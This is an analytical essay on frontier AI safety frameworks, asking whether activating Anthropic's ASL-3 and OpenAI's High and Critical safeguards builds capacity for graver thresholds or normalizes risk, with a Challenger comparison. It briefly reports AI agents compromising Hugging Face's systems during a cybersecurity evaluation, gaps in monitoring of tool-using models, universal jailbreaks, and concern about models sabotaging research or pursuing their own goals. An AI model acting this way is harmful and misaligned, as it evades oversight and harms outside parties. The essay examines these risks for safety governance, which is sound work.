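# Does activating AI safeguards at early danger thresholds prepare developers for graver ones?

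## Capability thresholds and what happens when a model reaches one

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names dangerous capabilities its models might develop and commits to specific protections if they do. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, followed in December. Both frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are written descriptions of a level of ability (such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon) at which the developer must respond more strongly.

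A developer activates stricter safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, or when the developer cannot show that it hasn't. Anthropic and OpenAI have done this repeatedly since May 2025, and each time they released the model. On one view, those activations were good training, because people who have built the defenses, run the tests and carried a decision through the company will do better when the danger is greater. The opposing worry is that the companies have mostly practiced releasing models, and that crossing a danger threshold has started to look ordinary. The answer depends heavily on what a developer must do at each threshold, and these requirements differ.

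Companies still largely write their own frameworks, though the law now affects them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

### From evaluation to release

An activation begins with evaluation, followed by judgment, safeguards and release. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) describes these steps. OpenAI first runs automated tests on every covered model. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that would suggest the model may have reached a capability threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, along with the best supporting software available, because a determined attacker would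 try to get the same performance. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. The committee can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model.

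Test scores alone rarely settle the matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied a model released in September 2026, gives a good sense of how much judgment is involved. OpenAI ran four tests for its High level in biology:

- On 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, OpenAI set the bar at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra got about 56%.
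- On errors in unpublished laboratory protocols, Astra scored about 48% against a bar of 36.4%.
- On a multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge, it cleared the 80% bar only after OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers, which lifted the score from 63% to 90%.
- On errors in published protocols, it fell short even with that adjustment, at 45% against 54%.

OpenAI also suspected that two of the three tests Astra passed had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between strong models. As a precaution, it decided to treat the model as High, and added that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

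Once the committee has found that a model crossed a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could come about, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work and the risk that remains. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The committee then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can recommend release, ask for more testing or call for stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards, since it can reuse the ones it built for earlier models.

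Anthropic's procedure put the burden of proof more explicitly on the company. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 14, 2025, a model needed a full assessment if it was notably more capable than the last model fully assessed. "Notably more capable" meant either a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which combines raw computation with better algorithms, or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other techniques for getting more out of a model. Anthropic then had to make the case that the model was far enough below the threshold. If it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

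If Anthropic could not rule out that a model was dangerous, that was enough to activate the safeguards under this policy, even if no one had found that it was. While it upgraded the safeguards, Anthropic also had to check that the model did not need the next level up. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, then shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, before going ahead.

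### What the levels describe

Anthropic uses separate, easily confused names for its thresholds and its safeguards. The most relevant threshold here is CBRN-3, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A model reaches CBRN-3 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate science degree.

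AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is the set of safeguards required at the CBRN-3 threshold, and it consists of a deployment standard and a security standard. To meet the deployment standard, Anthropic must show that its defenses hold up against persistent attempts to misuse the model for CBRN weapons. The security standard is meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could use them to run the model without Anthropic's protections. It covers theft by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not by state programs that specifically target Anthropic or by around ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

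OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, in each of three categories. A model at High significantly increases an existing danger, while a model at Critical creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". OpenAI describes the abilities as follows.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives "novices" (anyone with basic relevant training) meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a novel pathogen in the top US danger class; or, connected to equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat with no human involved |
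| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, either by automating entire operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice | Finds previously unknown flaws and builds working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened critical systems with no human involved; or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
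| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

OpenAI's High level in biology is close to CBRN-3, because both concern what a person without much expertise could do with the model's help. OpenAI assigns a level separately in each category. It placed Astra at Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement.

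The High threshold for self-improvement is unusual because it requires stronger security but no new safeguards against misuse. OpenAI treats it partly as an early marker for the Critical threshold. The company wrote that Critical self-improvement will require large investments in safety research, operations and security, and that it must have made significant progress on them by the time a model reaches High. At least for this category, then, the framework already includes the idea that an earlier threshold should prepare a developer for a later one.

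### Activations since May 2025

Four activations mark the first use of a new level or the first use of a level in a new field:

- **May 2025.** Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the first time it had gone beyond its baseline safeguards.
- **Mid-2025.** OpenAI began applying its High safeguards in biology. It had set out its preparations in June as its models approached the threshold, as the company recalled in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).
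- **February 2026.** OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, a date it gives in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).
- **September 2026.** OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It released the model two days later, with OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describing it as the company's first at that level.

The first of these was a precaution. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but had warned that a model in the near future might. The company put the safeguards in place early so that it could develop and refine them before they were necessary. It ruled out the need for anything stronger than ASL-3, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if further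 testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

A developer that activates safeguards because it is unsure whether a model has reached a threshold gains experience building and running them, but it may learn little about handling a model that is known to be dangerous. More than a year after OpenAI first activated High safeguards in biology, it still described Astra's High rating there as precautionary. In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI said on August 7 that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and by September 1 it had concluded that the model met that threshold.

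### Release with safeguards, or halt

At both ASL-3 and High, a developer may release the model once the safeguards are good enough. There may be a delay, perhaps an expensive one, but each framework describes what the developer has to build before release.

At the Critical threshold in all three categories, OpenAI committed itself to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Keeping the model in-house would not satisfy this commitment, because it restricts development as well as release. At the High threshold for biology and cybersecurity, by contrast, the company adds protections before release.

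Read literally, this clause is weaker than it first sounds, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has *specified* a standard, which it writes itself. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says it must also have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development. Together, the two passages seem to mean that OpenAI must stop, write the standard and meet it, and may then continue. Neither passage permanently bars the release of a model that reaches Critical. OpenAI also said in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, which would have given it a chance to write the missing standard in advance.

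Under its earlier rule, described in a February update on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025), the company could further develop only models that scored "high" or below after mitigation. That rule was based on the danger remaining once safeguards were in place, whereas the April clause first requires that an adequate standard exist. A developer could satisfy the newer condition by drafting a document, although it would still have to meet the separate requirement to reduce the risk.

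OpenAI may also adjust its own requirements if another company releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other company.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was somewhat more specific about when the company would stop using or training a model. If a model required ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not fully put in place immediately, the company could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those measures were not enough, it would replace the deployed model with a less capable one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause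 the training of any model at least as capable as the one that required ASL-3 security until that security was in place. Anthropic promised to run exercises for incident scenarios, including a pause in training, and to prepare people inside the company for a possible pause.

These are serious commitments, and it would be remarkable for a company to delete the weights of a finished model. Anthropic expected to rarely, if ever, need the stronger measures because interim protections were available. More importantly for the graver thresholds, the detailed instructions cover only a developer that has fallen behind on ASL-3. That developer already knows which safeguards it needs and has to stop, or partly stop, until it catches up.

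The policy specified very little about the ASL-4 standards. Its CBRN-4 threshold covered a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons program, for instance by designing novel weapons. Anthropic expected such a model to require ASL-4 deployment and security standards, and said it would explain what those involved in "a future update". The only firm detail appeared under a separate threshold, for dramatic acceleration of AI progress, where Anthropic noted that ASL-4 security would protect the model's weights against theft by state-level adversaries. For ASL-3, by contrast, the policy listed seven deployment criteria and four security criteria, and estimated that 5 to 10% of employees would have to work on security.

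As a backstop, Anthropic committed to describing the safeguards for each threshold "at minimum before training or deploying any model that reaches that threshold". This was similar to OpenAI's Critical clause, since Anthropic could not knowingly train a model that reached a threshold before writing the standard for it. But a developer often learns what a model can do only by training and testing it, and the policy had no separate procedure for what to do if a model turned out to have reached CBRN-4 while ASL-4 was still undefined. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In the notes to an April revision, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause development even where the policy did not require it.

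## The argument that activating safeguards builds capacity

According to the capacity argument, developers that activate safeguards at early thresholds build abilities they will need at graver ones, where releasing a model may no longer be acceptable even with safeguards. People at Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made this argument in passing, while explaining a launch or a policy change. Each has made a different part of it, and some were talking only about preparing for the next threshold.

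### Anthropic's reasons for starting early

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons why Anthropic activated ASL-3 before it knew whether Claude Opus 4 needed it. The company wanted to be ready to apply the protections before it might have to, and it wanted to get started because it expected to revise them repeatedly. It warned that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

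New defenses have bugs, and it is better to find them on a model that may not need the defenses. Anthropic also expected operating under ASL-3 to reveal problems it had not foreseen.

By the time Claude Opus 4 launched, Anthropic had many safeguards to operate. It had trained classifiers, models that check users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of content, at first only about biological weapons. Slower monitoring systems looked for anything the classifiers had missed. Anthropic paid outside testers to find universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a system's safeguards, and planned to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks of a discovery. It had a procedure for vetting customers with a legitimate need for blocked material. It had also added more than 100 security controls, and 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related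 roles.

Both of Anthropic's reasons, however, concern ASL-3 itself. The company wanted to be good at implementing ASL-3 safeguards by the time a model definitely required them, which is a more modest aim than preparing for ASL-4.

Anthropic did describe one security measure as preparation for a more drastic one. It had begun to limit how fast data could leave the computers that hold its model weights, so that a thief would need a long time to copy them. Anthropic called this a "forcing function", a requirement that makes an organization do safety work it would otherwise postpone, because staff first had to work out how data was leaving its systems. The more drastic measure, which the company thought it might eventually need, was to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. This is a small example of the capacity argument, in which developers learn from an early control and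 that knowledge makes a much more drastic one feasible later.

### Karnofsky on coordination inside the company

Holden Karnofsky gave a fuller version of this argument in February 2026. He had helped develop the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and later joined Anthropic, where he led the rewrite of its policy. His main example of success under the old policy was resistance to jailbreaks. He believes that Anthropic's models are harder to jailbreak, in the narrow areas that the classifiers cover, than they would have been without something very much like that policy. He added that some of the "muscles" the company had built would be broadly useful if it later tried to build robust defenses against misuse.

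The policy affected research priorities, since Anthropic's researchers worked on the classifiers largely because of the pressure it created. But Karnofsky attributed much of the gain to coordination. For the classifiers to protect anything, people across Anthropic had to:

- build them into the production systems that serve Claude to customers;
- keep those systems running smoothly and cheaply with classifiers that were still strong enough;
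- update the production systems whenever the classifiers changed;
- deal with complaints from customers whose legitimate requests the classifiers had blocked;
- decide which customers should get exemptions;
- make sure that partners offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same classifiers and followed the same basic rules.

These tasks were split among departments with different managers and priorities, and among people who disagreed about what was dangerous. Failure at any one task could undo the work on the others. If a partner platform ran no classifiers, for instance, an attacker could use that platform instead. Karnofsky thought that without a common goal, only some people would have made the work a priority, leaving the defenses weak. The policy set that goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments to coordinate the work.

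It is harder to say why the policy was effective. Karnofsky thinks it was mostly because everyone in the company knew leadership had publicly committed to the goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance and might have to answer to someone senior. Nick Joseph, also of Anthropic, had emphasized money in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. Anthropic could earn no revenue from a model that needed ASL-3 until it could deploy the model safely, which put the safety teams "under the same pressure as our product teams".

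These explanations have different implications for graver thresholds. If public commitment motivates staff, a published goal of being ready to halt training could motivate them just as well. If Joseph is right, staff are motivated by having a product to release, and their motivation would fade at a threshold where no set of safeguards makes release acceptable. ASL-3 doesn't show which explanation is right because the public goal and the commercial deadline came together. Karnofsky also had a reason to favor his explanation, since he was introducing a policy that replaced the implied commitment to pause with public goals, and arguing that such goals could still drive the work.

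Anthropic also benefited from documenting its safeguards. Karnofsky worked on the report in which Anthropic made the case to its board and the public that it met the ASL-3 standard. By collecting the information in one place, the company learned where its defenses were weakest and which parts of its case mattered most. Afterward, when someone proposed changing the classifiers or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in the next update. Anthropic drew on this experience when it committed in February 2026 to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months.

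Karnofsky was nevertheless "pretty uncertain" that resistance to these particular jailbreaks had been worth all the energy and priority it received. He thought the researchers who built the classifiers might have had better uses for their time, but he leaned toward thinking the project worthwhile because it was fairly quick and produced something usable. He also asked whether strong resistance on a few topics is better than moderate resistance on many. He thought the policy's effect on security was mixed, and that the urgency had gone by the time Anthropic turned to ASL-4.

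Karnofsky is not a neutral witness, because he is married to Anthropic's president, a cofounder, and so has a large financial stake in the company. The podcast host Robert Wiblin noted this when introducing a July 2025 interview with him. Karnofsky had also spent a year working on the policy whose effects he was judging. But he was explaining why Anthropic should replace much of that policy, and he volunteered doubts about its best-known success. His account of how the departments worked together is probably the most reliable part, because he saw it happen. His belief that the defenses would otherwise have been weaker is a counterfactual judgment that nobody outside Anthropic can easily check.

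### OpenAI's version

OpenAI came closest to making the argument a rule in its April 2025 framework. It treated High self-improvement as the point by which it must have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that Critical self-improvement would require. This requirement is explicitly about a graver threshold, unlike Anthropic's two reasons for activating ASL-3 early.

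But it states what OpenAI must have done by then and does not explain how activating safeguards would get it done. Activation at this level requires only stronger security, so the research and operations would have to come from other work.

OpenAI described a more practical kind of preparation in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025). The company said it had already put early versions of its protections on several models below the High threshold, including o3. It had used what it learned to improve its technical systems and to "work out the kinks" in how human reviewers handled flagged conversations.

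OpenAI also found that testing biological safeguards takes two kinds of expertise, and few people have both. Most of the specialists it used to attack its defenses could not judge whether an answer was biologically dangerous, and most biologists had little experience in exploiting a model's weaknesses. For the most sophisticated tests, it put the two groups together in teams. A company could plausibly use the same solution in other fields, and this is the kind of lesson people learn by running the tests.

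OpenAI cited this episode when it announced on August 7, 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability for Astra. It wrote that its framework had already guided it through other transitions. As its models approached High capability in biology in June 2025, it said, it had strengthened safeguards, expanded testing, worked with outside experts and added security controls. It said it was now "applying the same principle".

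A principle alone is not much to carry over, because OpenAI could have applied it to Astra without reusing any tool or procedure from its work in biology. OpenAI made a more substantial claim on September 1, when it wrote that it had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February and had built on those improvements for Astra. For GPT-5.6, the previous generation, it had added classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity and had improved its coverage of universal jailbreaks. For Astra, it concentrated on making the model itself refuse more reliably, and checked that its defenses still stopped every jailbreak found in earlier rounds of testing. A growing collection of old attacks is a good example of something a developer can reuse from one launch to the next.

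But OpenAI also acknowledged that its earlier work was not enough. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published between those two announcements, called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the company's framework. OpenAI's monitoring of models in training and internal use had concentrated on the activities it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The company had to widen that monitoring and isolate its research systems more strictly. At least some of this preparation for Critical models was a response to an accident in which agents running on OpenAI's models compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

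### The five premises

Put together, these statements suggest an argument with five premises. Nobody quoted here asserts all of them.

| Premise | Anthropic | Karnofsky | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations produce useful assets, such as tools, procedures and skills | Asserts it | Asserts it | Asserts it |
| The assets would not otherwise exist | Credits its policy with stronger safeguards | Asserts it for resistance to jailbreaks | Leaves it open |
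| The assets last | Says it has kept improving the ASL-3 safeguards | Gives one example, the continuing influence of the ASL-3 report | Asserts it for safeguards, which it expects to reuse |
| The assets fit graver thresholds | Suggested it for one security control in 2025; doubted in 2026 that the success of ASL-3 would carry over | Asserts it for future defenses against misuse | Says it built on earlier safeguards for Astra but needed a broader approach |
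| Normalization does not cancel the gain | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |

Normalization here means habituation: people come to treat crossing a danger threshold as ordinary because earlier crossings ended without visible harm.

If the first four premises each hold only in part, the losses multiply. Suppose half of what an activation produces would have existed anyway, half of the rest is out of date by the time a model reaches a graver threshold, and half of what remains is of no use there. An eighth of the original value is left. The fractions are invented, and the true ones surely differ from asset to asset, but they show how a developer can learn a great deal and still be poorly prepared. Even an eighth may be well worth having. If a model needs stronger safeguards now, the developer has to build them anyway, and any preparation for later is an added benefit.

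Activating safeguards clearly produces assets, but the prospect of reaching a threshold is enough to get some tools built beforehand. Before Opus 4 launched, Anthropic tested its ASL-3 classifiers by using them to guard Sonnet 3.7 and inviting outsiders to attack them. OpenAI tried out its biology safeguards on o3. Google DeepMind (2025) also applies protections before its models reach the company's thresholds. Activation adds the experience of running these tools at full strength on a product that people depend on. Most of the tasks on Karnofsky's list, such as handling complaints and deciding on exemptions, hardly arise until customers are using the protected model.

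The claim that these safeguards would not exist without early activation is more convincing for the classifiers than for the security controls. Classifiers use computing power and sometimes block paying customers, so a company has little commercial reason to run strict ones against a rare danger. Security controls protect the company's most valuable property, and Anthropic said that many of those it added were established practice at other security-conscious organizations. It would probably have adopted some of them anyway as it grew.

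Copying between companies complicates this premise. In the interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky argued that a leading company can reduce risk by developing safety measures cheap enough for its competitors to adopt, with the classifiers as one example. Anthropic reported in 2026 that some other companies had introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. OpenAI noted that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's. If companies copy one another, one developer's activation can save others years of work. But copying also makes it harder to tell what any one company would have lacked without its own activations, because it could have borrowed from the others.

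The evidence on whether these assets last covers less than a year and a half, during which both companies kept and improved their main safeguards. Anthropic had reserved the right to switch its protections off if it found that Opus 4 did not need them. Had it done so, it would presumably have lost some of its operating experience. Some assets also last longer than others. A classifier needs retraining as attackers change their methods, while a habit of justifying each exemption could survive many generations of models, provided that the people who have the habit stay or pass it on.

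Most of the disagreement will be over whether the capacities built this way fit graver thresholds. Karnofsky's claim about "muscles" covers defenses against misuse, which are only part of what a graver threshold may require. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that ASL-3 had been feasible for one company at reasonable cost, but that this might not hold at higher levels, where some protections could be impossible without collective action.

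A footnote in the April 2025 framework gives a further reason for doubt. OpenAI observed there that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. A Critical model by definition creates a new kind of threat, so experience should be a less reliable guide at the thresholds for which the capacity argument needs it. Experience would still be of some use, because a team that can retrain a classifier in days can do so whatever the threat. But success against familiar dangers is weaker evidence of how the same defenses would perform against unfamiliar ones.

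Of the three, Karnofsky comes closest to answering whether normalization cancels the gain, with his story about the ASL-3 report. If staff must explain in public why they loosened a safeguard, they are less likely to loosen it casually. But this protects only safeguards that already exist. A company could carefully protect its classifiers and still become more relaxed with every threshold it crosses, because it trusts those classifiers.

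## Two objections: habituation and practice of the wrong kind

NASA is probably the best-known case of an organization that grew relaxed about a danger while following its own safety rules. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard, because a rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding these seals. In a 1996 book about why NASA kept flying, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process the "normalization of deviance". One objection to the capacity argument is that AI developers are going through the same process. Another is that they have built real abilities, but graver thresholds require different ones.

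### How NASA came to accept a known fault

Vaughan's *System Effects*, a later chapter that compares Challenger with the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, explains why people misread the evidence even though they had examined it. Some of it was mixed, because a flight with little or no damage would follow one with damaged seals, and engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Some was weak, because the unexpected damage happened in conditions so unusual that nobody thought they would recur. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the fault was no threat. Eventually the erosion became routine, and engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

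NASA did try to fix the seals. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers added heat-resistant putty as an extra barrier, and that their repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back. In her book, Vaughan traced a five-step cycle from a sign of danger to the next launch. In each cycle, NASA compared the new evidence with what it had accepted the time before. Its standard for acceptable performance drifted from conservative in 1977 to very risky by 1986 without the agency noticing.

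NASA's reviews were formal, adversarial and open to all, yet they reinforced the mistake. Senior reviewers in the four-level Flight Readiness Review depended on the project engineers for their information, so they ended up endorsing the same mistake. People who had followed every rule were convinced they had done everything possible.

NASA did ground the shuttle for faults that clearly threatened to destroy it, such as a cracked fuel duct. But it didn't make time to thoroughly study ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. An AI developer might likewise halt for an obvious danger and still carry on through an ambiguous one.

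### Activations as launches

OpenAI's procedure for activating safeguards matches Vaughan's five steps rather closely.

| Step | Space shuttle | OpenAI's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of danger | Hot gas erodes a seal | A model passes a score that OpenAI set in advance |
| Official acknowledgment | NASA recognizes the erosion as a possible danger | The Safety Advisory Group treats the model as having crossed a threshold |
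| Review | Engineers study the damage and try a fix | Staff write a Safeguards Report |
| Official acceptance | The Flight Readiness Review accepts the risk | The group finds the risk sufficiently minimized, and leadership approves |
| Launch | The shuttle flies | OpenAI releases the model |

Any sensible safety review has roughly these steps, so the resemblance proves little. The worry is what people learn from repeating them. Every activation since May 2025 has ended in a release with no visible catastrophe, and staff may come to see activation as one more stage of a launch. Each committee starts from safeguards that an earlier committee accepted, and anyone who wants to stop has to explain what is different this time. By the time a model reaches a threshold that calls for halting, the company has become very good at finding conditions for going ahead.

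A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Twenty-four shuttle missions returned safely before the Challenger disaster. If each flight had had a one-in-nine chance of disaster, a run of 24 safe returns would still have happened about 6% of the time. AI developers have a much shorter record. If each of the four activations described earlier had carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, all four would still have passed without one about two times in three. The shuttle's seals at least showed visible damage after flights, whereas a developer may never find out that its model helped someone plan an attack.

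### What the frameworks always allowed

The natural reply is that crossing a threshold is not deviance. NASA's engineers had not expected the seals to erode, whereas no developer promised in its framework that its models would stay below the thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy a potentially catastrophic model without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic followed that plan when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

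Anthropic also erred toward caution, applying a higher standard to Opus 4 without knowing whether the model needed it, whereas NASA flew despite being unsure about the seals.

I find this persuasive as far as crossing a threshold goes.

But NASA had fixes too, and its confidence in them was part of the problem. The reply also depends on the required safeguards staying the same. If a developer relaxes its requirements as its models approach a threshold, meeting those requirements at the threshold means less.

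### Rules that moved as the thresholds approached

Anthropic has changed its requirements several times, and has usually said so publicly. In October 2024 it reported some lapses under the first version of its policy. It had finished one round of testing three days late, had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed its tests in one field to show the required safety margin. It judged that each lapse posed minimal risk. The new version of the policy extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin.

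This looks a lot like Vaughan's cycle, in which a review finds a departure harmless and the standard then shifts to allow it. Anthropic had respectable reasons, though. The three-month deadline had pushed teams to test often rather than well, and nobody knew how to calculate the margin confidently. Anthropic's openness about the change doesn't settle whether it fits the cycle, since everyone at NASA also knew about the seals.

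In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, another change that directly affected preparation for graver thresholds. It argued that thresholds do not fall naturally into levels and that it made more sense to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published the day Opus 4 launched, drew attention to the missing definition. Anthropic answered that its current policy did describe the capabilities that would call for ASL-4. But the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model nearing those capabilities, and the policy had none of these for ASL-4.

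On May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. It now excluded every insider working for a state, as well as sophisticated insiders acting on their own, meaning employees with access to systems that process model weights. Outside estimates of how many people that covers range from 50 to 3,000.

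Anthropic called this a minor revision and gave its reasons in a changelog, which is still included in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It argued that the biological danger at this level comes from many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. For models that automate AI research, the company was mainly worried about sabotage by the model itself.

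Each of these points has a decent answer. Someone might steal a model for commercial reasons and then let it spread. Criminal groups often break into companies by taking over an employee's account, so it is hard to keep them out with security that doesn't cover the employees with the most useful access. ASL-3 security also has to last until a model needs ASL-4, when the model could be far more valuable to a thief.

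Anthropic may have lowered its security standard because it could not meet it, a suspicion that Karnofsky's account gives some support. He wrote that people at Anthropic had disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it meant protecting the weights even against sophisticated technical staff with authorized access, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thought the company probably met even without its new limits on outgoing data. The May revision settled the disagreement in favor of the lower standard. Anthropic may still have complied throughout, for instance by using temporary measures, but its security teams practiced on an easier problem than many readers of the policy had assumed.

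None of this is good evidence of habituation, however. All three changes came before Anthropic first activated ASL-3, so they cannot have resulted from earlier activations. They better fit another part of Vaughan's account, in which NASA's schedule and dependence on annual funding produced a "culture of production" that favored launching over delay. Anthropic loosened its rules as the burden of following them came closer. That is worrying, but it would probably have happened without any practice at crossing thresholds.

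### The dispute over version 3.0

The February 2026 rewrite is harder to classify. Karnofsky began pushing for it a year earlier, before the first activation, so it too began under the pressure of approaching burdens. But he also drew on what happened afterward. Nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk from its models was high, despite a well-funded randomized trial. Karnofsky concluded that it had been a mistake to expect that crossing a single line would persuade the world to act. That may well be sound learning, but normalization would feel the same to the people experiencing it. They would find the first crossing less momentous than they had expected and so take later ones less seriously.

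*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, describes the main change as a different starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong requirements and could lower them if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones, and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The exception for reckless competitors covered only an "extreme emergency" in 2023, and the policy's second version extended it to any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections.

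Anthropic's new policy dropped one threshold entirely. Under the old policy, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher required a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach this threshold but that ruling it out was getting harder and more subjective. The company had already promised a sabotage risk report for each clearly stronger model and had just published one for Opus 4.6, so it did not abandon the work. Williams and Freund also stress that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections, which is an important difference from NASA's slide.

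The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accused Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. He said this made it harder to trust the company and harder for AI developers and governments to coordinate, though he gave Anthropic credit for admitting the change in advance. He also worried that Anthropic would invest too little in precautions once it no longer faced the prospect of having to stop. He thought public goals might help, but that missing one would not look bad enough to create the same pressure.

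Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as calling the old policy "obviously unworkable." Habryka thought Anthropic was right to abandon it but should answer for having made the promises. Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them, and some had said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the company against state hackers. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supported the new version, conceded that the company and many of its staff had made the early commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and called this poor judgment.

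Chris Painter of METR came closest to Vaughan's concern. He liked the new public risk reports but worried that, without thresholds as tripwires, danger could rise slowly and never set off an alarm. This complicates the habituation objection, because if fixed thresholds protect against gradual drift, a developer that abandons them may drift faster than one that keeps crossing them.

The best evidence against habituation is that Anthropic recently chose to slow down, which a company that had completely lost the ability to hold back would not have done. In November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described the voluntary steps it had taken in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve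 safety*.

Mowshowitz promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. It is too early to say whether the pause Anthropic announced on November 30 qualifies. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news, so investors, at least, did not treat the pause as an expensive sacrifice.

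### Good practice for a different problem

Even a developer that stays alert may have practiced the wrong things. Version 3.0 offers unusually direct support for this objection because it comes from the company with the most experience of ASL-3. In 2023, Anthropic had hoped that by the time it reached the higher levels, the danger would be clear and governments would help with safeguards that no company could manage alone, but that had not happened. The research organization RAND had described its own highest security level as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but said this would defeat their purpose.

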